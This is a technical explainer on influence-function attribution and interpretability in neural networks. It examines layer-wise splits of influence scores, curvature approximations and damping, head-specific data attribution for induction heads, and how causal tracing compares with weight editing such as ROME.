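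The block-diagonal approximation was worse in deeper networks. After 100 passes, dropping cross-layer curvature accounted for 6.6 percent of the curvature error with one hidden layer, 9.2 percent with four and 12.6 percent with eight. It accounted for 8.8, 25.0 and 26.3 percent of the lost LDS at the same depths.

Hong and colleagues also compared the size of the cross-layer blocks with that of the whole matrix, measuring each as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This ratio rose strongly with depth and fell slightly during training. Some of the rise occurs because a deeper network has more pairs of layers. If every block were the same size, the ratio would still rise from 0.71 with two weight matrices to 0.94 with nine. The LDS results are better evidence that the missing curvature matters.

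Even those results are rough. With one hidden layer and 100 passes, dropping cross-layer curvature accounted for 8.8 percent of the lost LDS in a network with 16 hidden units, 47.3 percent with 32, 25.4 percent with 64 and 42.8 percent with 128. There is no obvious reason for the share to vary this way with width, so at least some of the variation is probably noise. The shares also depend on the order in which one adds the approximations, since dropping cross-layer curvature after switching to K-FAC could reduce LDS by a different amount than dropping it before.

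Hong and colleagues tested no transformers and caution that their results may not carry over to them. They made the matrices invertible by ignoring every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value, rather than by damping, and did not test other cutoffs.

Damping makes cross-layer curvature less important, but a small amount may not help much. In the two-layer example, a training example that directly affects only layer 1 has a score of $1/(1.8+\lambda)$ with the full matrix and $1/(1+\lambda)$ with the block-diagonal one. Without damping, the block-diagonal score is 1.8 times the full-matrix score. Damping at a tenth of the layers' average curvature, the rule used for the 52-billion-parameter scan, reduces this ratio only to 1.73. With $\lambda = 10$ the two scores differ by 7 percent, but the calculation is then little more than a dot product of gradients.

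Because all of Hong and colleagues' LDS figures are for total scores, they cannot show which layers' terms are too high or too low.

### The eigenvalue correction in language models

EK-FAC's advantage over K-FAC is clearer in small classifiers than in language models. In every setting that Hong and colleagues tried, replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC made the score worse, accounting for 18 to 46 percent of the total drop in LDS. *Under the Influence*, which tested GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, reports no clear improvement from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. It therefore uses plain K-FAC, which saves a pass through the training data.

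Hong and colleagues predicted the results of retraining, while *Under the Influence* checked whether high-scoring sentences had a chosen property. A rough ranking may be enough to find relevant sentences even when the individual scores are inaccurate. *Under the Influence* also compressed the gradients before fitting K-FAC and divided each score by the sizes of the gradients. The compression could discard some of the directions that the K-FAC correction would improve.

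Neither result shows whether the correction matters for the split by layer. K-FAC's curvature estimate is least accurate where a layer's activations and output gradients are strongly related, so the error could be larger in some layers than in others. Suppose K-FAC doubled all of one layer's terms. If that layer's terms gave the same ranking of training examples as the terms from the rest of the network, the overall ranking would not change, but the layer would appear to contribute far more than it should.

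### The argument from large vocabularies

Hong and colleagues used networks with only ten output classes. For models with many more, such as language models, they justify dropping cross-layer curvature with the proof mentioned earlier from *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

But the proof is about blocks within a single layer. Each block holds the curvature for one unit's weights, and the theorems compare these blocks with the curvature between units in the same layer. The simplest case is a linear classifier with $C$ classes and a separate set of weights for each class. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$, the curvature within that class's weights is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the curvature between classes $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $-p_ip_j$. Before training, every probability is roughly $1/C$, so the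 curvature between classes is smaller in magnitude by a factor of about $C-1$, which is 9 for ten classes and 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Dong and colleagues prove similar results for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. Relative to the diagonal blocks, the off-diagonal blocks shrink in proportion to $1/C$ within the output layer and $1/\sqrt{C}$ within the hidden layer. The block-diagonal approximation used for influence scores keeps all of these entries, because it keeps a whole block for each layer. It discards only the entries between different layers, and the theorems do not show that those are small.

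Dong and colleagues offer only an experiment and a partial explanation for curvature between layers. They trained a network with eight hidden units on random data with 500 classes. With the loss used for language models, the cross-layer part of the Hessian initially had stripes, which faded during training. They explain this with a formula in which the cross-layer entries are proportional to the model's prediction errors, which approach zero as the model fits its training data.

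Terms proportional to the prediction errors belong to the residual, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. As they vanish, the Hessian approaches the Gauss-Newton matrix, but we can't infer from this how much cross-layer curvature the Gauss-Newton matrix still contains. That curvature depends on the predicted probabilities and also shrinks as the model becomes certain of its answers, but so does the curvature within each layer. A factor that appears in both the within-layer and cross-layer blocks cannot explain why the cross-layer blocks are smaller, and Dong and colleagues make much the same objection to an older theory of why Hessians look block-diagonal.

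Dong and colleagues also cite observations of near-block-diagonal Hessians in two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. These are more encouraging, though "block-diagonal" can again refer to blocks within a layer. A large vocabulary may well reduce cross-layer curvature too. One could test this by repeating Hong and colleagues' measurement on networks that differ only in their number of classes.

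### Rescaling two layers

Some choices of weights can change the layer terms without changing the network's predictions. For example, if two adjacent layers have no biases and a ReLU between them, doubling all the weights in the first layer doubles the ReLU's output. Halving all the weights in the second layer cancels this, so the network still computes the same function.

But its gradients are different. A small change to a weight in the first layer now affects the output half as much as before, and a small change to one in the second layer affects it twice as much. Suppose the dot product between the query gradient and the negated training gradient was 1 in each layer. Both gradients halve in the first layer and double in the second, so the dot products become 0.25 and 4. The first layer's share of the total falls from 50 percent to 6 percent.

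The curvature matrix corrects for this. Rescaling divides the first layer's curvature by 4 and multiplies the second layer's by 4, which exactly cancels the change in the dot products. K-FAC and EK-FAC make the same correction. But damping can undo the correction, as the table shows for layers that both have a curvature of 1 before rescaling.

| Calculation | Layer 1, before | Layer 2, before | Layer 1, after | Layer 2, after |
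|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Exact curvature, no damping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant damping of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Damping at a tenth of each layer's average curvature | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Constant damping adds 0.1 to a curvature of 0.25 in the first layer and to a curvature of 4 in the second, so it reduces the first layer's term much more. Heavier damping brings the result closer to the dot product's. If $\lambda$ is 1, the rescaled layers have terms of 0.2 and 0.8. Damping in proportion to each layer's average curvature avoids the problem because the damping changes by the same factor as the curvature.

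The same thing can happen inside a transformer whose MLPs use ReLU. The two matrices of an MLP are in the same layer, and a dot product over both would rise from 2 to 4.25 after rescaling, while the other layers' terms would not change. The layer would seem more important even though the model's behavior was unchanged. This is a good reason to distrust layer comparisons based on plain TracIn scores. Cosine similarity within a single matrix does not have this problem, since it does not depend on the size of the gradients.

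Proportional damping doesn't fully solve the problem either, because one can also rescale individual units. Suppose a layer has two units, each with a curvature of 1 and a contribution of 0.91 to the layer's term. Doubling the weights into one unit and halving the weights out of it changes the layer's curvatures to 0.25 and 1, so the damping, a tenth of their average, becomes 0.0625. The contributions are then 0.80 and 0.94, and the layer's term falls from 1.82 to 1.74. This effect is much smaller, but the term still depends on how the network is written down.

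### Damping and flat directions

Proportional damping has its own drawback when a layer's curvatures are very unequal. Suppose layer A has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 in its two directions, and layer B has a curvature of 1 in both. The query gradient and the negated training gradient are both 1 along A's flat direction and along one direction of B, and zero elsewhere.

When damping is a tenth of the average curvature, A's average of 5.05 gives a damping of 0.505 and a term of $1/(0.1+0.505) = 1.65$. B's damping is 0.1, and its term is $1/1.1 = 0.91$. A constant damping of 0.01 gives terms of 9.09 for A and 0.99 for B.

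| Damping | A's term | B's term | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Constant, 0.01 | 9.09 | 0.99 | 90% |
| Constant, 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.91 | 85% |
| Constant, 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 65% |
| A tenth of each layer's average | 1.65 | 0.91 | 65% |

Under the proportional rule, A's steep direction lowers A's term even though neither gradient has a component in that direction. If the steep curvature were 1,000 instead of 10, A's damping would be about 50 and its share would drop to 2 percent.

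A real layer has millions of directions, so one steep direction would not affect the average this much. But Dong and colleagues note that many studies of neural networks find many small curvatures and a few much larger ones. If the large ones dominate a layer's average, the damping may exceed the curvature in most of that layer's directions. The rule would then shrink the terms of layers with very unequal curvature more than those of other layers.

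In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the flat directions matter in networks trained on small images of either handwritten digits or clothing. They used EK-FAC to sort the directions by curvature, then calculated influence scores from only those with a curvature above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was substantially higher when they included the flatter directions. Damping suppresses these directions most, so heavy damping can remove useful information from the score.

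Iterative methods such as LiSSA, which refine an estimate by repeated small corrections, also add damping that the user did not choose. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $J$ corrections with step size $\alpha$ is roughly the same as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 corrections, this adds 0.1, so a researcher who intended a constant damping of 0.01 in the example above would in effect be using 0.11.

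There may be no correct damping value, because damping is part of the PBRF's definition. A constant value penalizes a movement of a given size equally in every layer, while the proportional rule penalizes it more in layers with higher average curvature. Both calculations can be accurate and still give different shares, because they describe different hypothetical changes to the network.

Comparing queries gave the better evidence in the 52-billion-parameter scan, but it does not fully avoid this problem, because damping affects steep and flat directions differently. Suppose a second query and training example act along A's steep direction. Their gradient product is 30 there and 1 in B, as before. Larger products are normal in steep directions because the curvature along a direction is the average squared gradient.

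| Damping | A's share, query using the flat direction | A's share, query using the steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.01 | 90% | 75% |
| A tenth of each layer's average | 65% | 76% |

The first query's influence is more concentrated in layer A with constant damping, but the second query's is more concentrated there with proportional damping. Damping can therefore reverse a comparison between queries, though the example doesn't show that it did so in the scan. To check, researchers could recalculate the layer terms for the same queries with several values of $\lambda$ and both damping rules. They wouldn't have to refit the curvature, because EK-FAC adds the damping afterwards.

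Checking that the total scores are stable would not be enough, because two damping values can rank groups of examples in the same order while dividing each score differently among the layers. Heo and colleagues found that their comparison of methods for scoring groups held up under different damping values, but they compared the methods by how well the total scores ranked the groups.

### Putting cross-layer curvature back

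Wang and colleagues designed their method, ASTRA, to calculate influence with the full Gauss-Newton matrix. It begins with the EK-FAC answer and corrects it repeatedly. Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the query gradient, $\mathbf{P}$ the EK-FAC matrix and $x_k$ the current estimate of $(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{q}$. The next estimate is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(\mathbf{P}+\tilde{\lambda}\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})\,x_k - \mathbf{q}\big].$$

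The expression in square brackets is the remaining error, which is zero once $x_k$ is correct. Here $\tilde{\lambda}$ is the damping for the EK-FAC matrix. The product $\mathbf{G}x_k$ includes the curvature between layers and can be computed without storing $\mathbf{G}$. ASTRA estimates this product from a new random batch of training examples at each step.

In the two-layer example with $\mathbf{q} = (1,1)$ and no damping, the block-diagonal answer is 1 for each layer. Applying the correction with a step size of 0.5 gives successive estimates of 0.6, 0.56 and 0.556, and the third matches the exact answer to three decimal places.

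Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on regression, image classification and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2, they fine-tuned 1,000 models to measure the true effects of changing the data. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost every setting, typically around 0.5, and averaging the scores of several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, an image classifier, where the averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

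These gains don't measure the effect of cross-layer curvature alone, because ASTRA also corrects EK-FAC's errors within each layer. In ResNet-9, much of the gain probably comes from correcting the extra assumptions EK-FAC makes for convolutional layers. Separating the two effects would require running the same corrections on a matrix with exact blocks for each layer and zeros between them.

With a more accurate total, the split among layers still depends on whether ASTRA applies the inverse to the query gradient or to the training gradient.

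The same choice arises in a Bayesian approach. Heo and colleagues cite *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper by Kreer and colleagues. The general idea is to replace the inverse with sampling. Suppose one draws many sets of weights near the trained ones, from a normal distribution with covariance $(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$, and records the query's log-probability and the training example's loss for each set. To a first approximation, the covariance between the log-probability and the negative loss is the influence score, including all the terms that involve two different layers.

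One could score a single layer by holding every other layer fixed while sampling. With exact curvature, this would give the ordinary layer term. One could instead let all the layers vary and count only the changes in log-probability that come from the chosen layer's weights, which would give the division by the layers whose weights move.

These methods could still help test the patterns in existing layer splits. Researchers could take a few hundred passages from a scan like the one of the 52-billion-parameter model and divide each passage's influence among the layers with EK-FAC, then with ASTRA in both directions. ASTRA needed only a few hundred corrections per query in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although dividing influence by moving weights would require a separate calculation for each passage. If the influence for mathematics queries still peaked in the middle layers under all three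 divisions, the missing cross-layer curvature could not explain the peak.

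## Influence restricted to a single component, tested by retraining

A layer term predicts a change in the probability of a completion, but researchers can also estimate how a training example affects one small part of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (MDA), Chen and colleagues scored training text for its effect on single attention heads. They then removed or duplicated the highest-scoring text and retrained the models to see whether the heads developed differently.

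### Induction heads

Most of the experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Harriet Vane" has appeared in a text and "Harriet" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that "Vane" comes next. This works even for names that never appeared in training, because the head copies from earlier in the same text.

The behavior requires two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in a lower layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "Vane" holds the information that "Harriet" came just before. An induction head in a higher layer uses this information to attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and raises the predicted probability of the token it finds there.

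### A score for one head

To calculate an MDA score, one chooses a component, takes its parameters $\theta_c$, and defines a probe function $f_{\text{probe}}$ that measures how well the component does its job. The score for a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_c} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta)^\top\, \hat{\mathbf{H}}_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta),$$

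where $\hat{\mathbf{H}}_c$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature for those parameters alone.

For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention that each position gives to the one before it, on sequences of random tokens. The parameters are the head's query and key matrices, because its other two matrices do not affect where it attends. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues repeat a block of random tokens and find, for each token, the one that followed its previous occurrence. The probe is how much the head's own output adds to that following token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The parameters are all four of the head's matrices.

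A layer term restricts the parameters but still predicts the log-probability of a completion, which depends on the whole network. MDA also restricts the parameters, but it replaces the log-probability with a measure of the head's own performance. With exact curvature, the MDA score would predict how much better the head would copy if the example had slightly more weight and only this head could learn from it.

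The probe still depends on other parts of the network, since an induction head can copy correctly only if a previous-token head in a lower layer works. Training text could therefore improve the probe by changing the previous-token head, an effect that MDA does not count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that adding up influence along the whole path would mix the text's effects on the two heads.

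### Removing and duplicating the highest-scoring text

Chen and colleagues trained four models from the Pythia family, following the published recipe but saving more checkpoints while the heads were forming. The table gives the settings for induction heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Parameters | Head | Training steps covered | Passages scored | Passages removed | Passages duplicated |
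|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Layer 3, head 3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | Layer 5, head 10 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The researchers scored every passage from the listed steps. For each model, they removed just under 10 percent of that text, a much smaller share of all the text in a full training run. For the largest model, they duplicated about 12 percent. They removed passages by setting their gradients to zero and duplicated passages by inserting extra copies at a chosen step, such as step 900 for the smallest model.

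The experiments measured each head by its prefix-matching score, which is the attention it gives to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. In all four models, removing the passages with high influence scores delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random passages had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

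The heads eventually reached similar scores with and without these changes, so the chosen text mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Chen and colleagues also masked a random 95 percent of the passages during part of the smallest model's training, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the formation of these heads depends on the training data as a whole rather than on a small set of special passages.

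### The controls

Any repetitive text might help an induction head, in which case the scores would add little. To check, Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected passages, matched for subject area and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The selected passages still had a stronger effect.

They also tried a probe that measured only where the induction head attends, and the passages it selected were less effective. But this probe also removes the head's other two matrices from the calculation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the probe from the effect of changing which parameters are included.

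As a further check on the prefix-matching score, the researchers set the attention head's output to zero on a synthetic copying task and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell. Both measures ranked the retrained models in the same order. Rankings of the training passages were highly consistent across random seeds.

The most useful control for testing whether location matters would keep the same probe but calculate influence through all of the network's parameters. If the passages selected this way were equally effective, restricting the parameters to one head would have contributed nothing to the result. Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches only on how much compute they need. Their retraining experiments therefore support using a head-specific probe and head-specific parameters together, but provide no separate evidence for restricting the parameters.

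### What the selected text has in common

The highest-scoring passages for the 14-million-parameter model are extremely repetitive. They include XML settings files with long, nearly identical strings of encoded data, LaTeX source, program code, database rows, and meaningless text that repeats "Aczg". This makes sense because an induction head reduces the loss most on repetitive text.

Chen and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 passages and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10 to 16 percent in the four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns taken from the smallest model's passages raised the score by 9.8 percent, while patterns from its own passages raised it by only 2.6 percent.

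The difference between 9.8 and 2.6 percent may be partly noise, but the smallest model's patterns clearly worked in a network with different weights, where a different head does the copying. The scores had revealed a useful property of the text, and using it did not require knowing which weights it would change.

The overlap between heads supports the same conclusion. In the smallest model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their top passages with each other and far fewer with three heads that do other things. The top 100,000 passages for one induction head also scored roughly ten times higher for other induction heads than for most of the remaining heads. When Chen and colleagues retrained with text chosen for a single head, the other induction heads changed too.

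In the 160-million-parameter model, the same kind of intervention strengthened some heads and weakened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26, and its role seemed to shift to other heads. Influence scores for one head can therefore be used to find data that promote copying, even when a different head ends up doing the copying.

In-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to make better predictions, changed along with the heads. It got worse when Chen and colleagues removed the high-scoring text and better when they duplicated it. They measured it by comparing the loss on a token late in a passage with the average loss on the first 50 tokens. They describe the results as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could also train other parts of the network to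 use context, because retraining let them all change.

### Learning that needs two heads to change together

Forming an induction head seems to require the kind of coordination among weight matrices that Grosse and colleagues warn Gauss-Newton methods cannot model. The induction head and the earlier head it depends on are each of little use for copying without the other.

Suppose a model's copying ability is $ab$, where $a$ is the strength of the previous-token head and $b$ is the strength of the induction head. Both start at 0.1, so the ability is 0.01. Training on some repetitive text then raises both to 0.6 and the ability to 0.36, a gain of 0.35.

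A first-order method multiplies each head's change of 0.5 by the current gradient, which is 0.1. It predicts a gain of 0.05 from each head and 0.10 in total. The other 0.25 arises only because both heads change. If both had started at zero, the gradients would have been zero and the method would have predicted no gain.

The same problem exists inside a single head, because attention depends on the product of the query and key matrices. Chen and colleagues use a joint curvature block for those matrices, which captures how their gradients vary together but not the effect of changing both matrices at once.

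The scores still found text that worked because selecting text requires only a good ranking. In the example, the same text benefits both heads, so a score for either head would rank it highly while underestimating its effect by a factor of seven. Chen and colleagues also calculated their scores at checkpoints where the heads were already forming and the relevant gradients were no longer close to zero, whereas Grosse and colleagues scored finished models.

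Chen and colleagues found that high-scoring passages were spread evenly through the training period, even though the induction head appeared abruptly. They infer that the head forms through steady accumulation. But their published algorithm scores all the text with one set of weights. If the text is in random order, this method would produce an even spread regardless of how the head formed.

A replacement experiment gives better evidence. Replacing the high-scoring passages in one 100-step interval with high-scoring passages from earlier or later in training worked much better than replacing them with random text. This suggests that no particular passage is needed at a particular moment. Similarly, *Under the Influence* reports that interactions between training examples matter considerably even for properties chosen because they plausibly depend on specific examples.

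### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, linked text to attention heads without using a gradient for each example. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recorded how the losses varied. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to a token $y$ that follows a context $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{(x,y)} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{(x,y)} - L\big).$$

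Here $\phi_C$ is the change in the overall loss $L$ when the component's weights vary and all the others stay at their trained values, and $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on that token. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that when a change to the head makes predictions worse overall, it also tends to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

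A layer term depends on the slope of the example's loss, but near a minimum that slope has almost no effect on a susceptibility. Moving the head's weights in one direction raises the token's loss and moving them in the opposite direction lowers it, but both moves raise the overall loss by about the same amount, so their contributions cancel. The susceptibility therefore depends mainly on the curvature of the token's loss, which is roughly how much any disturbance to the head worsens the token's prediction.

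Baker and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. They looked for the main patterns in how susceptibilities varied across heads and tokens. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second.

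The next largest pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, yet it separated the heads involved in induction, including the previous-token heads, from all the others in all four training runs examined. Scores restricted to one head can therefore be nearly identical across heads, and the part that distinguishes the heads may be very small.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this second pattern to change the training data. They retrained models of the same design, giving the tokens most strongly linked to induction a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. They trained four models at each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

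This effect was stronger than the delay Chen and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that Wang and Murfet reweighted the induction-related tokens throughout training, while Chen and colleagues removed less than 10 percent of the passages, and only from a limited period. The previous-token heads in the first layer responded much like the induction heads in the second. Reweighting the tokens therefore affected both halves of the circuit, but the experiment cannot show whether it affected each half directly or one through the other.

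A second experiment shows why successful retraining doesn't confirm the explanation behind a score. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, using data that also fit a simpler rule, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Theory predicts that training favors simpler solutions, so they added examples meant to make the counting solution more complex and encourage the models to learn the nesting rule instead.

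More models did learn nesting, and average accuracy on strings that distinguish the two rules rose from 0.31 to 0.50. Wang and Murfet had predicted this result because they expected the added examples to increase the complexity of the counting solution. Its measured complexity fell, but the complexity of the nesting solution fell further, which shifted the balance toward nesting. A score for one head could likewise select effective text even if the text mainly affects other parts of the model.

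### Splitting influence by pathway

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, divide a training example's influence into two "pathways". They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of "I can't", their proxy for refusal, from 75 features at layer 10.

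They then took one training step on a single prompt and reply and calculated how the formula's coefficients would change. The step affects the coefficients by changing the features ($\Delta X$) and the log-probability of refusal ($\Delta Y$).

These are measurements at two points in the same network, and the first point feeds into the second. A change to the weights in layer 3 can alter the features at layer 10 and, through them, the probability of refusal, so it can contribute to both pathways. A change to the weights above layer 10 can affect only $\Delta Y$.

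One feature responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. Training on refusals of harmful requests changed its activation about as much as training on harmless replies did, but raised the log-probability of refusal more. This extra increase could have come from the layers above layer 10, or through features in layer 10 that the formula leaves out.

The formula is also a rough summary of the model. It correctly classified 67.3 percent of one set of harmful prompts as refused or not, compared with 62.6 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

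Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, with and without the ones that human reviewers had judged misdirected after seeing their scores. Accuracy on 200 test prompts was 79.5 percent with these examples and 84.0 percent without them, but it had been 85.0 percent before any fine-tuning. Using fewer examples might therefore have helped regardless of which ones they removed. They used one training seed and did not test removing an equal number of random examples.

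### A test that limits which weights can learn

The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Wang and Murfet have the same limitation as the filtering experiments. They show that the selected text affects the heads, but not that it acts through the heads' own weights. Repetitive text could instead strengthen a previous-token head, and the induction head could then learn from almost any text.

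A more direct test would control which weights the selected passages can update. Each training step would compute one gradient for those passages and another for the rest of the text, then set the first gradient to zero for certain weights before adding the two. The selected passages would then update only the other weights, while the rest of the text would update all of them.

To test an induction head, one could compare four training runs.

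| Run | Weights that the selected passages can update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All |
| Full removal | None |
| Head blocked | All except the induction head's |
| Head only | Only the induction head's |

If the passages act mainly through the induction head's own weights, blocking their updates to those weights should delay the head almost as much as removing the passages entirely, and the head should form nearly as early in the head-only run as in ordinary training. Blocking should make little difference if the passages act mainly through lower layers, and the head should then form late in the head-only run. The comparison should use the time at which the head forms, since a blocked head can still learn from the other text and catch up. Blocking updates to the same weights from random passages would show whether the masking itself disturbs training.

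The two heads might also depend on each other too much for either simple answer to be right. In the earlier example, text that raises both strengths from 0.1 to 0.6 improves copying by 0.35. Blocking either the induction head or the previous-token head reduces that gain to 0.05. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude that the text acted almost entirely through the head they blocked.

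The same method could test a whole layer, but the result would depend on whether the other layers are frozen. If they are, the experiment measures the effect that a layer term is meant to predict. If they continue to learn from the rest of the data, they can adjust to the change, and the experiment measures the share of influence that enters through the chosen layer when cross-layer curvature is included.

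In the earlier example of two layers with a shared curvature of 0.8, layer 1 would have an effect of 1 in the first version of the experiment and 0.556 in the second. Running both versions on a real network would show how much omitting the cross-layer curvature changes a layer's share.

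## What experiments on activations and weights say about the same layers

Researchers have also compared layers without influence scores. They copy activations from one run of a model into another, switch layers off, or rewrite weights directly, and measure how the output changes. People often cite the results as evidence for or against splitting influence by layer, but "where" has three meanings in this work.

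A layer's term in the influence score concerns where training would change the weights. Patching an activation or switching off a layer tests where the model uses information while its weights stay fixed. Rewriting a layer's weights tests where an edit works. These locations can differ, even in a tiny network.

Suppose two layers each add a single weight to a total, and the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive. The weight is 2 in layer 1 and 0 in layer 2. An extra training example about Seattle has a negated gradient of 1 for both weights. Changing layer 1's weight raises the loss on the rest of the training data more than changing layer 2's by the same amount, so the curvature is 4 for layer 1 and 1 for layer 2. There is no cross-layer curvature or damping.

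| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer term for the total | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fall in the total when the layer is switched off | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the total when an edit subtracts 3 from the weight | 3 | 3 |

Further training would act mostly through layer 2, the model currently relies entirely on layer 1, and editing either layer would stop it from answering "Seattle".

### Tracing a fact while the model runs

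Activation patching means running a model on two inputs, copying an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and seeing whether the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to look for facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
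2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" usually makes the prediction wrong.
3. In the restored run, the embeddings stay noisy, but one internal state goes back to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state to its noise-free value, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also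 had a strong effect, and attention mattered more there. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Grosse and colleagues describe the layer-restricted rankings, in which the middle third of layers gave the most thematic matches, and then write that their results align with this work. But for simple factual queries, they found that influence was concentrated in the upper layers.

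The two findings can both be right. Once the middle layers hold a fact, one more example of it might mainly adjust the upper layers that turn the fact into an exact word. The upper-layer influence could also correspond to the strong effects Meng and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. The scan cannot separate the end of the prompt from the subject's name, because each layer's term sums the gradient over all the query's tokens. Splitting that gradient by token would show whether the part from the subject's name peaks lower in the network than the part from the end of the prompt.

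The two studies also used very different models, and other studies also disagreed about where facts are stored. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reviews earlier work in which some studies found neurons for facts mostly in the top layers of BERT, while others found factual information already present in lower layers.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix. They treat the matrix $W$ as a lookup table that receives an input $k$ for the subject and returns an output that encodes its properties. ROME first searches for an output that would make the model state the new fact, then changes the matrix to

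$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the matrix's inputs and $\Lambda$ is the vector that produces the desired output. On a standard editing test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

ROME's formula resembles a layer term. $C$ is the same kind of matrix as K-FAC's $\mathbf{A}$, and for a single token, K-FAC without damping also predicts a weight change equal to an output direction times $\mathbf{A}^{-1}a$. But a layer term predicts the response to a tiny change in the data, while ROME changes the weights as much as the new answer requires. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that ordinary training would hardly change.

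*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME replaced the fact when applied to each of those layers. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

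This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the task most like causal tracing.

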